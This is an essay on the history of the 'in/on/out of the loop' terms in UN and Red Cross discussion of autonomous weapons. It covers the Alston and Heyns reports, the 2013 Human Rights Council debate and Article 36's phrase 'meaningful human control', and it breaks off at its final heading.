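# In, on and out of the loop: how the terms entered UN and Red Cross discussion of autonomous weapons, and why "meaningful human control" displaced them

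## The three loop terms and who was using them at the end of 2012

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have debated such weapons at the United Nations since 2013, and much of the debate concerns how far a person must stay involved in each decision to use force. Military writers already described a human as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", depending on how involved the person was. UN human rights experts used the same phrases in their early reports on the subject.

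Diplomats argued over "meaningful human control", a phrase from a British campaign group, and over rival formulas about human judgement. They did not write their draft rules in the loop terms, although those were short and familiar. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law journal article about the Pentagon's use of artificial intelligence, still sets the two vocabularies against each other.

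### What the loop is

The loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot and strategist, drew it from air combat in the Korean War and divided it into four steps, observe, orient, decide and act, which military people shorten to "OODA loop". *Understanding "the Loop"* (Marra and McNeil, 2013) illustrates it with a man who meets a boulder on a road. He sees the boulder (observe), works out that it is too heavy to push and too tall to climb but there is open ground to the left (orient), chooses the open ground (decide) and walks round (act). Boyd was interested in competition, where a pilot who completed the cycle faster and more accurately than his opponent could disrupt the opponent's cycle.

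Engineers later borrowed the scheme to describe machines. In a weapon the sensors observe, software interprets what they pick up, something or someone settles on a target, and the weapon fires. According to Marra and McNeil, this is the loop that people have in mind when they argue about where the human stands in drone warfare. The three positions are these:

- A human is in the loop when a person must decide on or approve each use of force before the weapon acts. The Reaper drone is an example: much of the flying is automatic, but people choose the target and fire the missile by remote control.
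- A human is on the loop when the weapon can select and attack by itself while a person watches and can override it. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, put the Patriot here, a land-based American system that defends against missiles arriving at short notice.
- A human is out of the loop when the weapon selects and attacks with no human input or override after activation. Examples from the time are mostly plans. Israel had remote-controlled machine guns on towers along the Gaza border, and the UN expert Philip Alston (2010), in his *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, described a future "closed loop" version in which nobody would take part in identifying, targeting or killing.

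Real weapons do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. In July 2010 South Korea began trials of a sentry gun, the SGR-1, in the demilitarized zone. Remote commanders decided whether it fired, so a human was in the loop, but Alston cited media accounts that the gun could also fire on its own. Changing a setting would then move the same gun into a different category. With a "fire and forget" missile, the pilot picks the target and the missile does the rest without him. Schmitt and Thurnher, both at the US Naval War College, call such a missile "semi-autonomous" because a person selected the target. On that reading, being in the loop means having chosen the target, even if no one can stop the attack after launch.

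Marra and McNeil thought the loop terms "too imprecise" to show what distinguished drones from older technology. They asked what it meant to be inside, outside or on the loop, and why it mattered. They proposed describing a machine's autonomy by three attributes: how often it interacts with its operator, how much uncertainty in its surroundings it tolerates, and its "level of assertiveness". These are matters of degree, which three terms do not capture well. They conceded that the underlying cycle is also a simplification, since its stages overlap in time and feed back into one another.

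### What lay to hand in late 2012

Loop wording was by then common in American military planning. A 2003 study by the US Joint Forces Command had "Taking the Human Out of the Loop" in its title. In a 2009 long-range plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force expected technology to cut the time needed for the OODA loop to micro- or nanoseconds by 2047. It wrote that people would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The Air Force wanted commanders to keep the power to override, and said that political and military leaders would have to resolve the legal and ethical questions before machines could be authorized to make lethal decisions.

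Schmitt and Thurnher give military reasons for expecting the human to move outwards from the loop. Remote control takes many people (they cite one estimate of at least fifty-five for a single Predator drone). An enemy can jam the link between operator and aircraft. A force that waits for human decisions may also be slower than one that does not, which takes the argument back to Boyd. In this literature, the three phrases mainly described a trend in speed and manpower. They were not drafted as legal tests, though some officers treated a human in the loop as something to preserve.

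Two texts published in November 2012 gave outsiders categories for discussing autonomous weapons. On 19 November, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic released *Losing Humanity* (2012), which sorted weapons by whether the human was in, on or out of the loop and called for a ban on fully autonomous ones. Two days later, the Department of Defense issued directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Human Rights Watch (2013) called the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further action by a human operator. It does not use the word "loop". Its categories depend on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only what an operator has selected,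 while an autonomous one can select for itself, and the definition expressly includes autonomous weapons that a person supervises and can override. Schmitt and Thurnher matched the two schemes, pairing "in" with semi-autonomous, "on" with human-supervised and "out" with "fully autonomous". The match is useful but slightly inexact, because the directive has no separate class of "fully autonomous" weapons. In January 2023 the Department of Defense replaced the directive with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept the definition except that, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, it dropped the word "human" before "operator" and defined an operator as a person.

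Readers soon took the Pentagon's 2012 directive to require a human in the loop, which it does not. It required that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It permitted supervised autonomous weapons for the local defence of manned bases and vehicles against sudden or saturating attacks, provided that they did not select humans as targets. Other lethal autonomous weapons needed the approval of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) nevertheless credited the directive with a "basic requirement" that a human be "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. American officers have made the same mistake. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked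 on defences against drones, said that existing policy gave the military no authority to have a human out of the loop. The Washington think tank CSIS corrected him in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

### The law and the institutions

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, come up constantly in this debate. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and to avoid or at least reduce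 harm to civilians.

All three call for judgement about a particular situation, and an armed force has to arrange for somebody to exercise it. With a human in the loop, that person is easy to identify, at least on paper. Once the weapon selects the target, the judgement has to come either earlier, from the people who design, test and deploy the weapon, or from a supervisor with time to intervene. Schmitt and Thurnher observe that even a fully autonomous weapon always involves humans, since somebody has to program it and somebody has to decide to use it in a given battlespace. Opponents of such weapons doubt that decisions made so far ahead can meet the rules.

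The debate moved between three institutions with different powers. The Human Rights Council is a UN body of forty-seven states elected by the General Assembly. It appoints independent experts, most of them called special rapporteurs, to investigate a country or a theme and report back. Their recommendations do not bind governments. One special rapporteur covers extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, or unlawful killings, which is how weapons came before a human rights body.

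The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation based in Geneva and is not part of the UN. States have given it a role under the Geneva Conventions in protecting victims of war and promoting respect for IHL. It cannot make law, but governments take its reading of the law seriously. It had already raised autonomous weapons in a 2011 report.

States make treaties, and one obvious forum for treaties on conventional weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. Its parties attach protocols to it that prohibit or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. They work by consensus, which means a single state can block a text, so any phrase in an agreed document has to be acceptable both to states that want to ban a weapon and to states that are developing it. In November 2013, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*,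 the 117 parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts in May 2014 on "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

### Alston's report of 2010

The loop terms were in use at the UN by August 2010, before a special rapporteur took autonomous weapons to the Human Rights Council in 2013. Alston, then special rapporteur on executions, devoted part of his last report to the General Assembly to robotic weapons and used loop wording in four of its paragraphs.

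With the armed systems then in service, he wrote, people chose the target and fired the weapon, so that there was "in military terminology" a "man in the loop". His examples were the Predator and Reaper drones and the Israeli Harpy. The Harpy is an odd choice because it searches for enemy radars and dives on them, and many later writers count it as an autonomous weapon. Two paragraphs later he reported that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", in a sentence taken almost word for word from the Air Force's 2009 plan, which he cited in a footnote.

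Alston noted that military representatives of some states, including the British air marshal Steve Hillier, expected humans to stay in the loop for lethal decisions for the foreseeable future. He contrasted this with the Israeli and South Korean gun towers, which he described as systems "with the capacity to take humans out of the lethal decision-making loop". At the time, soldiers still made the decision to fire in both cases, so he was describing what the towers could do or were planned to do.

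The fourth use is the only one that is part of an argument. Alston warned that with "man-on-the-loop" systems, technology might be outrunning people's capacity to supervise it effectively and lawfully. He cited research in which operators' performance fell by an average of 50 per cent when they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at once. The figure is only indirect evidence, since flying two aircraft is a different task from supervising weapons that run themselves. But it is relevant to the weakest assumption behind the "on the loop" category, which is that a person in a position to override a weapon will be able to do so in time and for good reasons.

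So all three positions are in the 2010 report, but Alston never defined them or presented them together. He complained about terminology, but the words he wanted states to agree on were "autonomous", "autonomy" and "robots", not "loop". His recommendations do not use "loop" either. He asked the Secretary-General to convene a group of military and civilian representatives, lawyers, philosophers and engineers, and suggested that they consider whether states should ever permit fully automated lethal force.

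Alston also raised legal questions that the loop terms could not answer. He thought it was generally easy to establish who is responsible when a person operates the robot remotely and makes the final decision to use lethal force. This becomes harder as automation increases, when responsibility might lie with the programmer, the officers who approved the program, the commander, or the soldier who could have exercised oversight and did not. Alston asked what level of supervision a human must exercise over a robot to be responsible for what it does. The term "on the loop" describes the supervisor's position but does not specify that level. It was also unclear to him what criteria could establish that a robot was capable of the judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions that soldiers themselves often find difficult, especially in cities.

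His successor, Christof Heyns (2013), cited this earlier work in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* and repeated the call for an expert group, but he also included the three loop terms among his definitions.

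## The loop terms in the 2013 UN report on lethal autonomous robotics

Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law, dated his report 9 April 2013 and presented it to the Human Rights Council on 30 May. He called its subject "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs. The three loop terms appear in paragraphs 37 to 43, where he set out his vocabulary. He offered it as a starting point, since other writers might define the key terms differently.

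### The definitions, paragraph by paragraph

In paragraph 38 Heyns defines LARs as robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is almost the same definition that the Pentagon's directive gives autonomous weapon systems. He adds that the important element is the robot's autonomous "choice" about the target and the use of lethal force.

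Paragraph 39 introduces the loop. Robots sense, think and act. Sensors give them some awareness of their surroundings, a processor "decides" on a response, and other parts carry it out. This is close to Boyd's cycle with the steps combined. The processor can give the robot more or less autonomy, which Heyns treats as a continuum from armed drones, with a human in the loop, to LARs, with humans out of the loop.

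Heyns adds that even when the weapon picks its own targets, people will at least remain in a "wider loop" (paragraph 40). They will program the robot's ultimate goals, decide to activate it and, if necessary, deactivate it. The weapon will turn those goals into tasks and carry them out alone. He gives no source for "wider loop" and never uses it again, but it affects what "out of the loop" can mean, because someone who can switch a weapon off can stop an attack if she knows one is coming. The wider loop thus includes part of a supervisor's job, and the main difference is that a supervisor is watching the weapon.

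Paragraph 41 deals with supervised autonomy, where a "human on the loop" monitors the robot and can override its decisions. Heyns doubts that the override is effective, because robots often decide in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind the decision. He concludes that in such cases humans are "de facto out of the loop" and the machines are in effect LARs.

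That conclusion undermines the three-way division he has just set out. The three terms sort weapons by the role their design gives to a person, but the test in paragraph 41 is whether the person could actually do anything. That also depends on how fast the attack develops, how many targets there are and what the screen shows, so the same weapon with the same operator could be on the loop in one attack and out of it in another. Heyns does not extend the test to operators in the loop, though it is hard to see why it should apply only to supervisors. An operator whose approval the weapon needs, but who has only two seconds and a symbol on a screen to go by, is formally in the loop but hardly better placed than the supervisor.

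Paragraphs 38 and 41 are also inconsistent about supervised weapons. A supervised weapon meets the definition in paragraph 38 because its supervisor need not act, so it can select and engage targets without further intervention. Under paragraph 41, it counts as a LAR only when the supervision is ineffective.

The last two paragraphs distinguish "autonomous" from "automatic" systems. For Heyns, an automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable environment, while an autonomous one can work in an open environment. An autonomous system's behaviour may be unpredictable, especially when it meets other autonomous systems. Autonomy in this sense has nothing to do with free will or moral agency, and he did not expect sentient robots soon. Unpredictable behaviour makes it harder for a supervisor to judge when to override a machine.

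### Where the wording came from

Heyns documents the definition of LARs more thoroughly than the loop terms. For the "select and engage" definition, he cites the glossary of directive 3000.09, with "see also" references to a British Ministry of Defence document on unmanned aircraft and to page 2 of *Losing Humanity*. For "sense, think, act" he cites Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*. The only stated source for the loop terms is a general note to the whole group of definitions. It lists the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued that robots could be made to obey the laws of war, as well as Noel Sharkey on automated warfare and a 2008 study by Patrick Lin and colleagues.

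Heyns wrote that both the Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch endorsed the definition, which slightly overstates their agreement. Human Rights Watch had pointed out in April 2013 that the directive's term "autonomous weapon system" included weapons under human supervision. Human Rights Watch's own term, "fully autonomous weapons", included them only if the supervision was too limited to count. The two organisations agreed fairly closely on what the machine does but disagreed on how much supervision excludes a weapon from the class. Heyns used the department's definition in paragraph 38 and something very like the Human Rights Watch exception in paragraph 41, which would explain why the two paragraphs do not match.

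It is a fairly safe inference that Heyns took the exception from Human Rights Watch. Less than five months earlier, *Losing Humanity* had described some weapons with a human on the loop as "effectively out-of-the-loop" because the supervision was so limited. Heyns cites that Human Rights Watch report several times. He also consulted members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots while preparing his own report, according to the campaign's coordinator (Wareham 2013, *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*). But the phrases were already in wide use. Alston had taken them from an Air Force plan that Heyns also cites, on another point. Schmitt and Thurnher cite an article by Markus Wagner called "Taking Humans Out of the Loop", a title close to one of Heyns's headings, although Heyns cites a different Wagner paper.

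### When a veto becomes nominal

Whether a supervisor can intervene depends on how much time passes between the moment she can see what the weapon is about to do and the moment it fires. Computing speed alone does not determine this, because a computer that decides in a nanosecond and then waits ten seconds before firing leaves her plenty of time.

Suppose a hypothetical system defends a base against rockets, with all numbers invented. A rocket will land 30 seconds after the radar detects it. The computer needs 5 seconds to establish the rocket's track and show the operator that it intends to fire. It must fire at least 10 seconds before impact, and it waits until that last moment. The operator therefore has 30 − 5 − 10 = 15 seconds in which to veto the shot. If she needs 2 seconds to notice the alert, 5 to check that the target is really a rocket and that no friendly helicopter is in the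 way, and 1 to press the button, she uses 8 seconds. She has 7 to spare, so she is properly on the loop.

Now somebody launches a rocket from closer in, and it lands 20 seconds after detection. The operator still needs 8 seconds but has only 5, so the weapon fires while she is assessing the alert. The weapon and her training are unchanged and the veto button still works, but she no longer has time to use it. With these figures, the veto is nominal for any rocket that lands less than 23 seconds after detection. More generally, she can use the veto only if T − d − f ≥ r, where T is the time from detection to impact, d is the delay before she sees the alert, f is the time before impact by which the weapon must fire, and r is the time she needs.

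The number of targets also matters. If several rockets like the 30-second one arrive together, the operator needs 2 seconds to notice the alert and then 6 seconds for each rocket. Two rockets take 14 of the 15 seconds available. Three would take 20, so the system fires at the third without any real supervision.

The example gives the operator as much time as possible, because it assumes that the system waits as long as it can before firing. If the system fires as soon as it has a track, the 15 seconds disappear and no human can react fast enough. An engineer can therefore remove the human from the loop by changing the setting that determines when the system fires.

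Heyns was worried about what information the operator has, as well as how much time. Seven spare seconds are of little use if the screen shows only the computer's own label, "rocket", because she has no independent way to check it.

Under a stricter rule that required her approval, the weapon could not stop the 20-second rocket, because she would approve 13 seconds after detection and the weapon has to fire by the tenth second. The Pentagon's directive allows supervised weapons against sudden or saturating attacks. Such attacks involve too little time and too many targets, the same two conditions that made her veto nominal in the example. The directive also bars these weapons from selecting humans as targets, which limits the harm from a missed veto, but a mistake could still bring down a friendly aircraft.

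### The weapons in paragraph 45

Heyns listed six existing systems or prototypes "with various degrees of autonomy and lethality". He did not place them on his continuum, so the last column below is inferred from his descriptions.

| System | What Heyns reports | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Taranis, British prototype drone | Searches for, identifies and locates enemies by itself. Engages a target only when mission command authorises it, but can defend itself against enemy aircraft | In the loop for ordinary attacks, unclear for self-defence |
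| Samsung guard robots, South Korea | People operate them, but they have an "automatic mode" | In the loop at present, perhaps out of it in the other mode |
| Phalanx, on US warships | Automatically detects, tracks and engages missiles and aircraft | On the loop if a crew is watching and has time to intervene |
| C-RAM, US land-based system | Automatically destroys incoming rockets, artillery and mortar rounds | The same as Phalanx |
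| Harpy, Israel | Detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters after launch, as a "fire and forget" weapon | Out of the loop |
| X-47B, US prototype drone | Takes off from and lands on aircraft carriers and navigates by itself | None, because he describes no use of force |

The X-47B shows that a machine can have a lot of autonomy but none over weapons. A single position on a scale cannot express this, because someone must first specify which of the machine's functions the scale describes. Taranis has the same problem, because its position on the scale differs between attack and self-defence.

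Once activated, the Harpy selects and engages targets without further human intervention, which is the definition in paragraph 38. Yet Heyns introduces the list by writing that nobody has yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. He does not explain the discrepancy. Perhaps he reserved that description for weapons that aim at people, or perhaps he thought of the Harpy as automatic. The second explanation is not very convincing, because a weapon searching for radars over enemy territory operates in a very open environment.

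The United States noticed the difficulty. Its delegate told the Council that some existing weapons met the report's basic definition of an autonomous weapon, citing the Aegis and Patriot defence systems, which could run in a "human-supervised autonomous mode". He was right if paragraph 38 is the test. UN Geneva (2013), the UN's summary of the meeting, mentions missiles with an "autonomous mode" but omits the human supervision, which matters most in deciding which loop term applies to them.

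Heyns admitted that clear lines were hard to find, because robotics develops in small steps and the same machine can have civilian and military uses. He reported a proposal to divide up a single attack, with commanders judging proportionality, at least at first, while LARs handled other parts. A human would then be in the loop for only some of the decisions in an attack.

### "Out of the loop" as a moral phrase

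Heyns returns to the loop in paragraphs 89 to 97, under the heading "Taking human decision-making out of the loop". Here he uses the phrase in a different sense, to ask whether people may hand the decision to kill over to a machine at all, and he says little about the operator's reaction time.

Heyns starts from an assumption he attributes to most legal and moral codes, that humans should decide when a life is at stake. In support he cites a Hague Convention requirement that combatants be commanded by a person, and the Martens Clause, an old rule of IHL that appeals to "the principle of humanity". He writes that removing humans from the loop also risks "taking humanity out of the loop". The legal support is thin, since requiring a person to command combatants doesn't mean requiring a person to pick each target. Heyns also reports, without adopting it, the philosopher Peter Asaro's bolder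 claim that IHL implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, so that any death a machine decides on is arbitrary.

Heyns's main argument is that it might be inherently wrong to let LARs decide whom to kill, even if they could comply with IHL and saved lives on average. The legal objections mostly concern civilians, but this objection applies equally to enemy soldiers. He calls it an "overriding consideration" because, if such killing is wrong in principle, better technology cannot make it acceptable.

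Heyns thinks it would be wrong to let a machine decide to kill, because a human being somewhere in the process has to make that decision and take responsibility for each life lost. Machines cannot do this because they have no morality and are not mortal. He concedes that soldiers are capable of depravity, but they also sometimes show mercy, while a robot built to meet the minimum standard will never exceed it. He also points to the two world wars, after which the people who had made the central military decisions resolved to found the United Nations. He connects this with the responsibility they had to bear for those decisions.

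The obvious reply, based on Heyns's own "wider loop", is that a human commander who programs a weapon's goals and activates it has decided to use lethal force. The historical argument is open to the same reply, since presidents and generals would still take the central decisions in a war fought with LARs. Heyns needs to show that one general decision is not enough, and his phrase "each life lost" suggests that he believed this. But an artillery officer who shells a position does not deliberate about each person in it either. Heyns partly allows for this when he speaks of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". His argument is strongest where a machine has replaced a person who could have considered the individual target.

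Humans can be out of the loop in one sense but not the other. When a ship's gun destroys a missile before the crew can react, the crew is out of the loop in the first sense, but no decision about whether a person should die has been left to the gun. An operator who approves every strike without looking is in the loop in the first sense, though no one has deliberated. People who heard Heyns warn about taking humans out of the loop could therefore agree with him while worrying about different things.

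Heyns does not fully commit to the moral argument. He writes that machines should not have the power of life and death over humans, but his conclusions put the burden on those who want to deploy LARs to show that "specific uses should in particular circumstances be permitted". If the moral objection overrides everything else, nobody could show this, at least for weapons that kill people.

### The moratorium and the missing phrase

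Heyns could leave that question open because he was proposing a moratorium. He asked the Council to call on all states to halt at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of LARs until there was an agreed international framework. He did not list research, having noted earlier that governments are reluctant to regulate it because of the value of free scientific study. He also wanted a high-level panel, with members from fields such as law, robotics, military operations and philosophy, to propose a framework and publish its report within a year.

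None of these recommendations contains a loop term. The moratorium applies to a class of weapons, and it is uncertain which weapons belong to that class. Under the definition in paragraph 38, a state would have had to stop using a Patriot battery even if a crew was watching over it. Under paragraph 41, that would depend on whether the crew could intervene in time. Heyns mentions strong arguments by experts that rules for LARs should be based on intent or use rather than technology, because robots combine so many components that have other purposes. The loop terms were not much help in writing such rules, as people mostly used them to classify machines.

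The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the report, although the campaign group Article 36 published a paper on the idea the same month. Heyns uses the word "meaningful" twice, once about international engagement and once about non-binding legal instruments. The nearest thing to a standard for the human role is the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgement", which he quotes when he commends its directive as a form of moratorium. Human Rights Watch (2013), in an announcement of 16 April 2013, made the common mistake of reading the directive as requiring a human in the loop. Heyns writes only that it prohibits LARs unless certain procedures are followed.

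### The Human Rights Council debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns reduced the three positions to two for the press. Wittes (2013) reprinted the press release in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*. In it, Heyns contrasted drones, where a "human in the loop" still decides whether to kill, with LARs, whose own computers would pick the target. He warned that LARs would take humans "out of the loop". This contrast left out the supervised weapons in between, which had caused the trouble in paragraph 41. It was still sensible for journalists, who knew about drones and could easily have confused them with LARs. UN News repeated it in *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

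The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) lists twenty states that spoke about LARs in the debate, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Argentina spoke for the Latin American and Caribbean group, and there were separate statements for the European Union and the Organization of the Islamic Conference. Some accounts give the number as 24. Wareham's list of speakers reaches 24 because it counts Pakistan twice and includes the EU, as well as Iraq and Uganda, which spoke about other matters.

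In the transcripts that Wareham published from the UN webcast, the EU was the only state or regional group to use the loop terms. Its representative said that international humanitarian law governed the use of all weapons, including those that select targets "without a human in-the-loop". This wording leaves unclear whether a supervisor on the loop would make a difference. When the British delegate restated the EU's point a little later, he said "without human agency" instead. He used "human agency" again to explain what drones have and LARs lack.

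Other delegations used their own wording. France wanted to preserve the role of human beings in the decision to open fire. Russia asked about the legal consequences of delegating decisions from a human being to a machine, and Switzerland said that states could never delegate their responsibility for lethal force. Brazil was troubled by robots with the power of life and death over humans. These remarks are closer to Heyns's moral argument than to his definitions. The transcripts are imperfect evidence of vocabulary, because nine of the statements by states and groups are UN interpreters' translations from Spanish, French, Russian or Mandarin. But the Americans and the British spoke in English, and both had good reason to know the loop terms.

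Few states supported acting on the recommendations as they stood. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium. Pakistan wanted to go further and ban the weapons, as states had banned blinding lasers under the CCW. The United Kingdom thought existing law was sufficient and opposed a ban. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* reports that the United Kingdom also rejected a moratorium, but its delegate does not mention one in Wareham's transcript.

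Several governments also thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong place for the subject. The EU and the United Kingdom preferred a forum concerned with weapons, and the United States wanted one that focused on humanitarian law and included military and technical experts. France and Brazil proposed the CCW, though Brazil also wanted the Council to examine the matter from its own perspective. None of them gave the loop terms as a reason for moving the discussion.

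Heyns used a different expression that day, telling the Council that human rights required that human beings "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war". The quotation comes from the South China Morning Post's *UN urges freeze on robot weapons*, and neither his written report nor the UN's summary of the meeting contains it. Two days earlier, at the campaign's Geneva event for diplomats, Asaro and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch had argued for "meaningful human control" over weapons and, as Article 36 recorded, for human control over each individual strike. Heyns may have borrowed the wording from the campaigners he had consulted, but no document shows it.

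## Where "meaningful human control" came from, 2013–2014

The phrase "meaningful human control" had been in print for five weeks when Asaro and Goose called for it in Geneva. Article 36, a British group that campaigns against weapons causing unnecessary or unacceptable harm, introduced it in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK government policy. The group had wanted a ban on fully autonomous armed robots since March 2012. In the paper, it made the ban part of a larger demand that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks.

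### A promise in the House of Lords

Article 36 started from statements the British government had already made. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Earlier that month he had written that no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets "without involving a human in the command decision-making process". Article 36 welcomed both statements and thought they implicitly ruled out fully autonomous weapons permanently.

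The Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note in 2011 that was hard to reconcile with them. It described a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, and that this would be "entirely legal" if the control system properly assessed the principles of IHL and met the rules of engagement. It expected trouble with proportionality and distinction, especially in crowded cities and coastal waters. Where targets were easy to tell apart and little else was nearby, it thought a degree of autonomous operation was "probably achievable now".

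So it was unclear what the minister had promised. He might have meant that a person would decide on each attack, or only that a person would send the weapon on its mission. Article 36 observed that nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon for which no human has set any parameters. Setting parameters is more or less Heyns's "wider loop", and Article 36 thought that a promise of human control clearly had to mean more than that.

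Existing weapons raised another difficulty, because Phalanx and some "sensor-fuzed" munitions already make the final choice of target. The argument that they are lawful depends on the operator understanding what the sensor responds to and controlling where, or for how long, it is active. But the doctrine note gave no guidance on how strict either condition should be. Article 36 feared that each new weapon would have a little more autonomy than the last, while ministers went on saying that it complied with the law.

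Article 36 also criticised the ministry for describing the legal rules of proportionality and distinction as problems that are difficult for a machine to "solve", as if they had a definite solution. It argued that these rules call for moral judgement by people who are free to break them, so better software would not remove its objection to machines applying them. That is a claim about what the law is for, and a government that cares only whether attacks turn out to be lawful could reject it.

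In the paper, Article 36 asked the United Kingdom to commit to meaningful human control over individual attacks and explain what that involved, to strengthen its pledge not to develop fully autonomous weapons, and to accept that a treaty was needed. It named three minimum requirements for such control. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why an object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

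The word "individual" matters because Article 36 conceded that an attack can include several target objects, but argued that control is no longer meaningful if a weapon carries out a string of attacks that each needed timely consideration. The government did not take up the idea of a treaty. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, had said in March that existing law was sufficient. In *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (April 2016), Article 36 was still asking the government what autonomous weapons meant for "human control" and "individual attack".

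### Published three days apart

The phrase "meaningful human control" appeared in print before Heyns's report was public, so campaigners cannot have come up with it after reading the report and finding its loop terms wanting. Article 36's paper came out on 23 April 2013, as its press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), confirms. According to Wareham, Heyns's report went up on the Human Rights Council's website on 26 April. Nor could Heyns have drawn on the published paper, because he had finished his report about two weeks earlier, dating it 9 April.

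Ideas may still have passed between them in private. Heyns consulted members of the campaign, and in his United Nations report he thanks the European University Institute for an expert consultation in February 2013. Nothing published shows that the phrase came up. The paper itself suggests a simpler origin, in which Article 36 took "human control" from Lord Astor's promise, added "meaningful" and specified what should be under that control.

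The new phrase did not replace the loop terms at once, even among campaigners. Article 36 made its April argument without them. But on the day it published the paper, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013), of which Article 36 was a founding member, announced that it wanted to prohibit "taking a human out-of-the-loop" in targeting and attack decisions. In the launch announcement from Human Rights Watch (2013), Goose said that a human should always be "in-the-loop" when decisions are made on the battlefield. IBTimes UK's *Rage Against The Machines* used both vocabularies. It described the weapons as "human-in-the-loop" and "human-out-of-the-loop" systems, then quoted Richard Moyes of Article 36 asking for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

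### The Berlin Statement

The term "human control" is older than "meaningful human control." UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Article 36 with coining the longer phrase but notes that the Pentagon's 2012 directive used "human control" in its definition of semi-autonomous weapons. UNIDIR also points to a statement that a group of experts adopted in Berlin in 2010.

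The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which four academics including Asaro and Noel Sharkey had founded the year before, convened the experts. The founders had used loop wording themselves in ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), where they wanted to prohibit armed autonomous systems and limit the range and weapons of "man in the loop" systems. They evidently did not think a human in the loop made a weapon harmless.

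The Berlin Statement does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control" or any loop term. Its central principle is that machines must not "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force, and that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for each such decision. The signatories allowed exceptions where automation was long customary or where there was a compelling case for using it to protect people from immediate threats. "Human control" appears only in a long note near the end, where they hope that arms control may help prevent the nightmare of losing human control over security, lethal force and the conduct of war, which is much broader than control over a single attack.

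The statement therefore anticipated the later concern and the demand for accountability, but it has no test for how much control is enough. It passed by majority vote, and some participants disagreed with its details or its politics. ICRAC dates the endorsement to October 2010, though the blog Moral Machines had already printed an excerpt on 25 September, under the title *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010). There is also a personal link to the later phrase, because Article 36's staff belonged to ICRAC by April 2013.

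### The person who presses the button

Article 36 brought the two vocabularies together in November 2013, in a memorandum for CCW delegates called *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). Having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop, it wrote, does not in itself ensure meaningful human control. Its example was someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, and who has no other information. ("Touching" was not one of the usual terms and may have been a joke at their expense.)

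A person who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light comes on meets the definition of a human in the loop, because the weapon can't fire without her. But she contributes no more than a wire from the light to the trigger would.

This example later became one of two premises. In a background paper of April 2016, Moyes of Article 36 derived the requirement for meaningful human control as follows:

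- Most people consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever.
- A person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts her, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

The premise about machines implies that there must be some human control, and the button example implies that this control must be substantial. "Meaningful" is the name for that threshold. The argument does not establish where the threshold lies, and Moyes did not claim that it did. He called the phrase "a space for discussion and negotiation".

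When people complained that "meaningful" was vague, he replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until somebody spelled out what they required. He preferred "meaningful" because it is general, where "appropriate" depends on context, and because it suggests human meaning rather than an administrative or technical procedure. But he didn't want the choice of adjective to delay anything. In its memorandum for the May 2014 CCW meeting, Article 36 (2014) had already listed "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as words for the same or a similar idea, and accepted "judgement" or "involvement" in place of "control".

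### Out of the loop, with some control

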